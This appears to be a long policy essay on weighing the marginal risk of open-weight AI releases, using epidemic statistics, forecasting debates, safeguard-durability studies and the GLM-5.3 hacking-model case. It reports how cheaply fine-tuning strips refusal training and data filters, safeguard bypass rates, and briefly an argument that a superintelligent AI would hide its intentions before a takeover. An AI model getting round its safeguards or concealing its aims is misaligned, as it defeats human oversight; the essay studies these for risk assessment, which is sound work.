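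The average is also very sensitive to the factor. If a tenfold increase in size made epidemics only five times rarer, the median would rise from 200,000 to about 270,000, but the average would rise from 1.2 million to almost 10 million. It is hard to tell from the historical record which factor is right. Among 30 epidemics that killed at least 100,000 people, about three would pass a million deaths if the factor were ten and about six if it were five, and a count of four or five would fit both.

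The real estimates follow a similar pattern. Righetti compared several published and surveyed distributions of epidemic deaths and found that most had an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Past epidemics are an imperfect guide to deliberate ones. Attackers would be trying to cause harm, but they might choose the virus that is easiest to make, which need not be the deadliest. The forecasters in Righetti's survey, especially the specialists, thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical pattern implies. If they are right, the average death toll is also lower than that pattern implies. Their judgement on this point affects the expected loss more than most of what a laboratory trial can measure.

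Uncertainty about the other factors creates a similar gap between median and mean. Righetti's median totals are 2,000 deaths a year without AI help (90% interval 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with it (1,200 to 305,000). The report calls these expected deaths, but an expected loss is a mean, which the worst simulations pull above the median.

If the simulated totals form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as these intervals roughly suggest, the means are about four times the medians, or 8,000 and 58,000. The extra expected deaths would then be about 50,000 a year instead of 12,000. The higher number is half of Greenblatt's figure, so much of the apparent disagreement between the two estimates comes from the choice of average. That choice also explains why Righetti's totals imply only 1.4 million deaths per epidemic when the model assumes 2.5 million.

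### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should ignore forecasts of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They discuss extinction rather than bioterrorism, but they give limits on open releases as an example of a burdensome policy that needs a better justification than such a forecast.

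They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use a reference class of similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no reference class. The second is to combine observation with theory. Astronomers can observe how the frequency of small asteroid impacts falls with size, then use physics to extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

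Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but the second never gives an answer below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

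The figure of 100 million forecasts depends heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in 100 is about an event rare enough for their answers to differ. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. The cautious forecaster would in effect predict ten events, and about five would happen. A thousand such questions would still be hard to write, and a forecaster who did well on them might do badly on pandemics.

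Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to lean toward overestimates. People who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it. The same scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty if an event they called impossible happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high.

The objection applies less to bioterrorism than to extinction, because some parts of the bioterrorism estimate have reference classes. Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of people with the right training and for the deadliness of epidemics, and weak for laboratory success, willingness to attack and the chance that a release spreads. Active Site's trial has since improved the evidence on laboratory success. The objection applies most strongly to willingness to attack, the chance of spread and the highest death tolls, for which even a strong historical record contains few cases.

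The record of past attacks provides limited evidence. No known biological attack has caused an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, but by the rule of three, 50 years without one rule out only a yearly chance above about 6%. Conventional terrorism has a much longer record, and an analyst can draw a trend line through its death tolls, as astronomers do with asteroids. But titotal warns in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such data are mostly unreliable in the extreme range that matters. Past trends may also fail to hold because terrorists, unlike asteroids, can change their methods.

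Forecasts of biological risk show some of the inconsistency that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median specialist in the 2022 tournament expected no biological weapons attack to kill 100,000 people by 2050, yet gave a chance of about 10% that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The second forecast also covers accidents and the decades after 2050, which could account for part of the difference. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. The group had only 14 biological specialists at the start and seven in the final survey.

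Specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about more severe outcomes. The specialists' median probability for an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity was 3%, about four times the superforecasters' 0.8%. For extinction, it was 1%, 100 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Forecasters therefore disagreed most about the outcomes that contribute most to a heavy-tailed average.

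Active Site's trial, in which 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, offered a rare chance to check forecasts against a result. Among the people the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed, superforecasters came closest, expecting 16%, while virologists expected 40%. The 15 most accurate respondents put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group.

This only modestly supports the suspicion that specialists overestimate risk. A difference of less than a factor of two is small compared with the spread within the group, where the middle half of respondents ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The errors also were not all in the same direction, since most participants in the earlier study predicted that AI would match virologists on a test at least five years later than it did.

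Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. When an analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "highly likely" meant, they gave widely differing probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

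Hickman also values how forecasts change over time. Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasters combining scattered evidence, but the question had an answer within months and the probability was never tiny, so it does not show that anyone can tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 0.03%.

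The reply is more persuasive about conditional forecasts, which state how much a probability would change if something happened. Hickman imagines two people who put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day, the first person raises their estimate tenfold and the second barely changes theirs, because only the second had expected such an attack. Their reactions show what they disagree about, and an assessor can look for evidence on it. Marginal risk is the difference between two conditional forecasts, one with the release and one without.

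A conditional forecast still needs a baseline risk, because a fivefold increase adds 1.2 percentage points to a yearly risk of 0.3% but only 0.12 points to a yearly risk of 0.03%.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they think forecasts of milestones, such as when AI will pass a certain test, can be useful to governments too. They ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, which a survey median alone does not provide, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough.

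Righetti's model lists the evidence for each factor and has an online version in which readers can enter their own figures. A sceptic who thinks attempts are ten times rarer than Righetti assumes can divide the result by ten, which cuts the yearly chance with AI help from 1.0% to 0.1% and the median death toll from 14,000 to 1,400. The disagreement is then about how many people would try to start an epidemic, and police and intelligence agencies may know more about that than any AI developer.

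## Allowing for defences and for a release that cannot be undone

Righetti assumed that practical obstacles, such as the police, would stop the same share of attackers with and without AI help. That may not always hold, because a published model may help attackers get past some defences and help defenders build others. Anyone who downloads the model can also try to remove its safeguards. Timing matters too, because a developer can add defences after a release but cannot take the release back.

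### How the 2024 framework counts defences

Kapoor and colleagues consider existing defences in the third of their six steps and possible new ones in the fifth. Either kind can act well downstream of the model. For sexual images made without consent, they think that stopping the spread of general image models is mostly hopeless, but that it is feasible to crack down on models specially adapted to make such images and to remove the images from large platforms. Considering defences can also raise the estimate of marginal risk, because police who can handle today's volume of child abuse images might not cope with a flood of AI-generated ones.

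Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from finding software vulnerabilities to be low, based on three assumptions that they stated in the last step of their assessment. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that defenders would invest in using them, and that "the offense-defense balance will not change dramatically" as models improve. Stating these assumptions was good practice, but the paper did not estimate what would happen if one of them failed.

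If two independent layers of defence each stop 90% of attacks, together they stop 99%. If a new model then lets attackers get past one layer, the share of attacks stopped falls only to 90%, but the share that succeeds rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

Kapoor and colleagues did not work through the six steps for a pandemic. Gopal and colleagues, whose 2023 study they graded, listed some existing defences, including immunity to past viruses and the small number of researchers able to assemble an influenza virus. An assessor has to be careful with the second, because a helpful model would weaken it. Gopal and colleagues also proposed legal liability and compulsory insurance as new defences. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence that these would work, especially against well-resourced attackers. Liability might make a company more careful about what it releases, but it is unlikely to deter someone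 who wants to start a pandemic.

### Ninety-nine per cent of many attempts

If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 500 | 5 | 99% |

A bank that faces 500 attempted thefts of $2,000 each can work with the average, because it hardly matters whether four or six thieves get through. If its defences stop 99% of attempts, it should expect to lose about $10,000 instead of $1 million. For an engineered pandemic, the last column matters most, since the first success may do most of the damage. An assessor who reports only that defences stop 99% of attempts omits the number of attempts, which the release may change. If easier access to a model raised the number from 50 to 500,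 at least one success would be almost certain, even though the defences still stopped 99% of attempts. To keep the chance of any success at 1% over 500 attempts, the defences would have to stop about 99.998% of them.

Fifty attempts at a biological attack is a lot, but not absurd over several years. The total could include many people like the would-be ricin poisoners whom specialists described to Righetti. Most of them would not know how to make a virus, and a defence that stops 99% of attempts may do so in large part because so many attackers are incompetent. If the model makes the typical attacker more competent, the 99% no longer applies.

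Real attempts are not fully independent either. A screening system might have a single flaw that lets everyone through. If there were a 1% chance of such a flaw and the system otherwise stopped everyone, the chance of at least one success would be 1%, however many people tried. That is much lower than 39%, but only while nobody finds the flaw, because attackers who talk to one another can share it and all get through.

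A single successful attack causes a contained loss if the damage is limited and someone can stop it from spreading. A stolen password usually exposes one account. Security engineers build software defences in layers so that an attacker who gets through one does not get through the rest. Some software flaws are much worse because millions of machines share the same part. Kapoor and colleagues mention Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used computer chips disclosed in 2018. A pathogen that passes between people is worse still because it can keep spreading without further help from the attacker.

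Defences can still act after the first successful attempt. If health services could stop nine in ten of the outbreaks that would otherwise become catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe over 50 attempts would fall from 39% to about 5%, the same improvement as stopping 99.9% of attempts instead of 99%. The assessor should record which defences prevent an attack and which limit its damage, because a disease-monitoring system still works after everyone has the model.

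### What defenders gain, and when

Open models help defenders in ways that closed models may not. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own computers, without depending on a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers using language models to improve a tool that tests open-source software for bugs, and Google using them to explain what a suspicious program does.

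Tse and colleagues say that these gains lower the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and reach attackers. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a month and existing defences stop 99% of them. Defenders use the new model to build a perfect defence, but they finish it two months after attackers start using the model. The chance that at least one attack succeeds in those two months is 18%. A theft in that period would cost $2,000, and the perfect defence would prevent all later thefts. A pandemic that began in that period would continue after the defence was ready.

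After a first cyberattack, defenders can usually still protect other companies. The victim can report the flaw, the software's maker can issue a patch, and every other company that installs it is safe from that attack. Defenders may get no such warning of a pandemic, because a virus can spread for weeks before doctors recognise it. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about a year after the outbreak began. Open models might help scientists design the next vaccine faster, but factories would still have to make it and people would still have to take it.

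Flaws in the model itself also take longer to fix when the weights are public. A company can fix a closed model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people running copies have to choose to install it, and an attacker would have no reason to.

Developers can shorten the defenders' delay by giving them access to the model before release. Tse and colleagues list several ways to do this, including access for vetted researchers and downloads limited to approved users. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights in 2026.

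### How long built-in safeguards last

Anyone with a model's weights can attack its safeguards. Filters that check questions and answers are separate programs, so a user can switch them off. Refusal training changes the weights, but Tse and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Developers have also tried "unlearning", or training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Tse and colleagues say these methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

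Keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter dropped about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training could withstand.

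Even if a defence raises an attacker's cost tenfold, the cost can still be small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter in that study would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to train a model. In their own tests, they trained models to predict protein sequences without data on viruses. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Further training on the missing data restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. The tests measured prediction, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough, and that controlling access to the models or the sensitive data may also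 be necessary.

The cost of undoing the filter rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a similar trend with a stronger method. They filtered the training text and also repeatedly trained the model, throughout its main training, to do badly on the unwanted subject. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for that subject. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one:

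| Size of model | After filtering alone | After filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 times |
| 1 billion weights | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

The twentyfold increase is large, but 2.09 million tokens (words or parts of words) is only about one ten-thousandth of the text that Glarou and Jaggi used to train the larger model. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights as that model, and nobody has shown that the trend continues at that size.

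Filtering also works better for some harms than for others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that filtering out a whole field of science can create a durable safeguard, but filtering out narrow topics or general tendencies, such as rudeness, does not. It also notes that filtering did not work when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. Hacking is especially awkward to filter, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. A second safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both supplied the information and trained the model further.

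An assessor therefore shouldn't credit a built-in safeguard with stopping a fixed share of attempts, because a single team that removes it can share the altered model with everyone. If each of 20 teams had an independent 10% chance of doing so, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would succeed. After that, the safeguard would stop only people who had not found the altered copy. Tse and colleagues advise developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk for open-weight models than for closed ones. An assessor can also recalculate the risk with every built-in safeguard removed. Forecasts of how much safeguards would reduce epidemic risk need the same check, since the ones that Williams and colleagues collected assumed that the most advanced models would stay closed.

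### The value of waiting

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

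Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this kind of irreversible choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of wild land that its owner could either preserve or develop. An owner who leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, but cannot get it back after clearing it. If the owner may learn in the meantime how valuable the forest is, leaving it alone has an extra value, called quasi-option value, that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines this as the gain in expected value from waiting, compared with the best choice the owner could make today. Even an owner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average result should count it.

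The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 10, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and the release would also cause a loss of 100. Delaying the release would reduce the benefit to 9.

| Choice | Result if the model is safe (95%) | Result if it is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −90 | 5 |
| Wait, and the delay reveals any danger | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
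| Wait, and the delay reveals nothing | 9 | −91 | 4 |

In the second row, the developer never publishes a dangerous model, so it gains and loses nothing if the model is dangerous. The quasi-option value is 3.55, the difference between 8.55 and 5. In the third row, the developer publishes the model anyway, so the delay only wastes time. Most real delays would fall between these two cases. With these figures, waiting is better than releasing now if a delay has more than a 22% chance of revealing a danger that exists. If the chance of danger were below about 1.1%, releasing now would be better even if a delay were certain to reveal it.

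Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the classic result that there is a case for delaying an all-or-nothing, irreversible choice with uncertain benefits when more information may arrive, even if waiting has drawbacks. They argue that it also holds for most choices about how much to invest. Publishing weights is close to all-or-nothing, because a developer cannot publish them to the world gradually.

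As the OECD says, delaying a release gains nothing if no further information can settle the question. Active Site's volunteers spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and preparing such a trial and analysing the results take more time, so a three-month pause would probably be too short for another one. Three months might be enough to fine-tune the model for harm and see how dangerous it becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. No delay would be long enough to measure a change in a one-in-1,000 success rate. A developer that wants to wait should say which tests it will run and which results would change its mind.

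People can also learn about a model's dangers by using it, which is an argument for early release. But developers can learn about them without publishing the weights, by selling access to the model and watching how people use it. They can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong, and users lose less from the delay in releasing the weights because they already get some of the benefit. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use an economic model to reach the related conclusion that society should adopt a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

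### Replies to the case for waiting

The loss of 100 in the example should include only harm that the developer could prevent by keeping the weights private. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users have got around their safeguards too. If a closed version would cause most of the same harm, publishing the weights adds less harm. Once the preventable loss falls below 29, releasing now is better than delaying, even if the delay would reveal any danger.

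A provider can respond to failures in a closed model, though, by closing accounts and blocking the tricks that attackers use. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and these measures stopped attackers after 50 attempts instead of 500, the chance of at least one success would fall from 99% to 39%. That is a large improvement, but a 39% chance of catastrophe is still terrible. An assessor who uses the closed model as the baseline therefore needs to estimate its risk rather than set it to zero.

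Another developer may publish an equally dangerous model. If the chance of this during the delay were three in four, and the second release would add no harm, the average preventable loss would fall from 100 to 25. Releasing now would then be worth 8.75, slightly more than the 8.55 from waiting. The assessor would need good evidence for that three-in-four chance, because every developer can make the same prediction about the others. By waiting, the first developer would also learn whether the rival published. If it did, the first developer could still publish its own model, having lost only the benefit of releasing sooner.

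Delay can also harm defenders more than the example allows. The OECD describes a similar difficulty with climate change, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but lets irreversible warming continue. Suppose hospitals were more likely to suffer a cyberattack without the open model, and that the attack also caused a loss of 100. Waiting would no longer be worthwhile if it raised the chance of an attack by more than 3.55 percentage points. An increase that large is plausible for hacking, where defenders can start using a new model within days. It is harder to see how public weights could protect people from a pandemic as quickly, since vaccines and disease monitoring depend on laboratories, factories and health services. Vetted vaccine researchers could also use the model while its weights stayed private.

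## Checking the assessment against events after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compare the assessment with what happens next. In autumn 2026, people did this publicly for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI that is unusually good at hacking. They drew different conclusions from the same few weeks of events, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a disaster or how soon to expect one.

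### A two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.AI had trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

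Z.AI also had a case for openness. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says that, according to Z.AI, the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.AI rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium or high severity. Software maintainers can fix such flaws, but an attacker who finds one first can exploit it.

According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights. If so, the delay was a change of practice.

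It is less clear that the two-week delay made the published copy safer. Z.AI described three protections: software that screens risky requests, software that monitors the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Someone with a private copy can get around such safeguards, as NIST (2026), the US standards agency, noted in July when it assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, which had seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. The delay probably helped the security partners more, because they got to look for flaws first.

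The weights came out at the end of August, under a licence that allows almost any use. In *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the education company DeepLearning.AI judged that the launch had given some credibility to both sides of the argument over open weights. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had warned on 17 August about open models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI sells closed models, so it gains if governments and customers come to distrust open ones.

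### What outside testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its assessment on 17 September. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading US systems.

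Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, but that defenders could benefit too.

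Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had restricted its own strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to chosen organisations, so a finding that a rival was careless suits its commercial interests. However, its results broadly match those of testers who had less at stake. The bypass rate also matters less than it seems to when a model's weights are public.

Comparing the models' abilities is more useful. Blanco's (2026) post *GLM-5.3*, on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance alone would often produce a gap of six.

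Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none and completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test.

In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and looked at how the model reached its answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In some runs the memorised code supplied an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. A high score on famous open-source projects may therefore overstate what the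 model could do with a company's private code.

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript. It scored each attempt from 0 to 16 by running the code that the model submitted. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80, and the institute's logs showed that it had submitted nothing on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that govern how a model's earlier reasoning is passed back to it and ran both models again. This time GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the tests in 日本時事新聞, gives the estimated usage fees for the whole set of tasks as about $679.

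An assessor who had stopped after the first run would have reported that the new model added no risk. The institute warns that not seeing an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it, because users of an open-weight model can change the conditions.

| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working attack | 12% | Claude Mythos Preview, 14% |
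| Irregular | Simulated attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 on a different set |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Average ExploitBench score out of 16, one try per task | 8.34 | Claude Opus 4.8, 5.22 |
| CAISI | Average ExploitBench score out of 16, best of three tries | About 9.8 | None in this report of the result |

These tests measure skill at parts of an attack. The Japanese institute ran the browser component on its own, without the layers that protect a real browser, and used only flaws that were already public. Its results show that the model can write working attack code for such flaws, but breaking into computers that people use would take more than that.

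Even so, GLM-5.3 clearly added to the attack capabilities that anyone could download. It took eight of the 41 flaws to the most advanced stage of attack, while GLM-5.2 took none. On 2 October, before testing GLM-5.3, the institute reported that advanced attack skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about five weeks by then.

### The disaster that did not come

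Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favours open models, argued in a post on 6 October that GLM-5.3 had reached the ability that made people fear Mythos Preview in April. He added that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Blanco, summarising the post, wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by that date.

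Lambert went further, writing that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents in that case, but thought the increase would look like an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. He argued that people who feared open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm, and that the evidence so far was against them.

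Joshua Saxe had made a similar argument in July. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he pointed out that tools for AI-written deception had been widely available for a few years without transforming crime, and that "the sky has not fallen". He also worried, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, about criminals running teams of hacking agents on their own machines, where no company can watch them. He still wants strong models to be widely available, because defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power.

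A rush of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting platform GitLab, in what some people called "Black October". Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument, "but I'm nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and he gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

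Lambert also looked up the warnings he had been arguing against. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert thought closer to reasonable. When some critics told Lambert that the AI safety community had never forecast a true disaster, he replied that what counts is how people hear a warning. That may be a fair complaint about communication, but it doesn't test the forecasts. None of the three quotations gives a date, a rate or a size of harm, so a calm September could not refute them.

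Another weakness of the inference from August back to April is that Anthropic had spent the months in between sharing Mythos Preview with defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic has an incentive to praise its own programme, and finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it. But if defenders fixed a good part of them, criminals who downloaded GLM-5.3 faced better-protected software than they would have in April. We would expect a calm September both if the danger had been exaggerated and if the defenders' head start had worked.

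October's disclosures are just as ambiguous. People usually disclose flaws to get them fixed, so a sudden rise may mean that defenders have better tools. The disclosures may also give attackers a list of targets, since many users are slow to update. Lambert read reports that emergency responders were strained as a sign that the system was working, but a strained system can work for quite a while and then fail.

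Attacks are also hard to trace to an open-weight model. When criminals misuse a closed model, the provider has records, which is how Anthropic could document an espionage campaign run largely by AI. Nobody keeps such records for a private copy of GLM-5.3. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud computers they had taken over. If investigators could identify the model in one attack out of ten, then after five attacks with GLM-5.3 there would still be a 59% chance that none had been linked to it.

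### What calm months and years prove

A period without harm after release can be strong evidence against a claim that harm would be frequent. The table assumes that disasters happen independently at a steady rate. It compares each of three claims about a release with the claim that the release will never cause a disaster, starting from even odds.

| Claim | Chance of three calm months if the claim is true | Calm time needed for odds of ten to one against it |
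|---|---|---|
| One disaster a month | 5% | 2.3 months |
| One disaster a year | 78% | 2.3 years |
| A 1.5% chance of disaster each year | 99.6% | About 150 years |

By the rule of three, three months without a disaster are just enough to reject a rate of one a month at 95% confidence. Lambert wrote less than six weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Even if the model caused an average of one disaster a month, a period that short would pass without one a little over a quarter of the time. His evidence was therefore suggestive against the most alarming version of the claim, but weak against milder versions.

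Assuming a steady rate also overstates how much a calm period shows, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool. If the rate had started at zero on the day of release and climbed evenly to one disaster per month over six months, the chance of no disaster by 6 October would have been about 87%, and the chance of none in the first three months about 47%.

For a rare catastrophe the record is close to useless. The forecasts of a human-caused epidemic that Williams and colleagues collected were 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% with more capable AI. A calm year has a probability of 99.7% if the first figure is right and 98.5% if the second is. Each calm year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 99.7/98.5, or about 1.012. After n calm years the factor is

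(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ

This takes about 190 years to reach ten. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of getting through that period without a catastrophe would be only 6%.

Three months without a disaster count heavily against a prediction of monthly disasters, but they shift the odds between risk estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% by only about a third of one per cent. An assessor who cites a model's clean record should therefore say which claim the record is supposed to refute. Lambert's own earlier post, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, partly does this. It concedes that the danger to computer systems is far more tangible than the biological danger people associated with GPT-4, which it calls more hypothetical. A few quiet months can be evidence about the danger to computer systems, but they leave opinion about the biological danger roughly unchanged.

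In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separates dangers by whether society can safely wait and see. If criminals use open-weight models to hack people, he expects some billions of dollars of damage, after which people will know how bad the problem is. He thinks a superintelligent AI planning to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor. In that case, a lack of incidents would not show that a system is safe, because a dangerous system would also cause none before it acted. An engineered pandemic falls between these cases, because the plotters would try to hide but, unlike the superintelligent AI, would often be incompetent.

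Long records, however, go out of date. At a conference in April, Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon said that historical frequency data had become insufficient for predicting cyber losses, now that attackers could use a flaw within minutes of its discovery. In *Schrödinger's Vulnerabilities*, Brown (2026) disagrees with her about the mechanism but agrees about the data. Insurers price cyberattack coverage using thousands of claims. If those claims no longer predict the next year's losses, fifty years without an engineered pandemic can hardly be a better guide, since nearly all of those years came before anyone had a capable AI model.

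### Counting plots instead of pandemics

Catastrophes are rare, but the events that come before them are more common, and people can count those. In Righetti's model, one release of a pathogen in five starts an epidemic. Suppose also that one serious plot in ten gets as far as a release, which is an invented figure, and treat all the epidemics in the forecasts as deliberate. The two forecasts then imply these numbers:

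| Event | Expected each year if the risk is 0.3% | Expected each year if the risk is 1.5% | Years without one for odds of ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.003 | 0.015 | About 190 |
| Release of a pathogen | 0.015 | 0.075 | About 38 |
| Serious plot | 0.15 | 0.75 | About 4 |

Four years without a serious plot would give an assessor as much evidence as 190 years without an epidemic. Serious plots would provide evidence even faster, since two or more in a single year would be 17 times as likely under the higher forecast as under the lower one.

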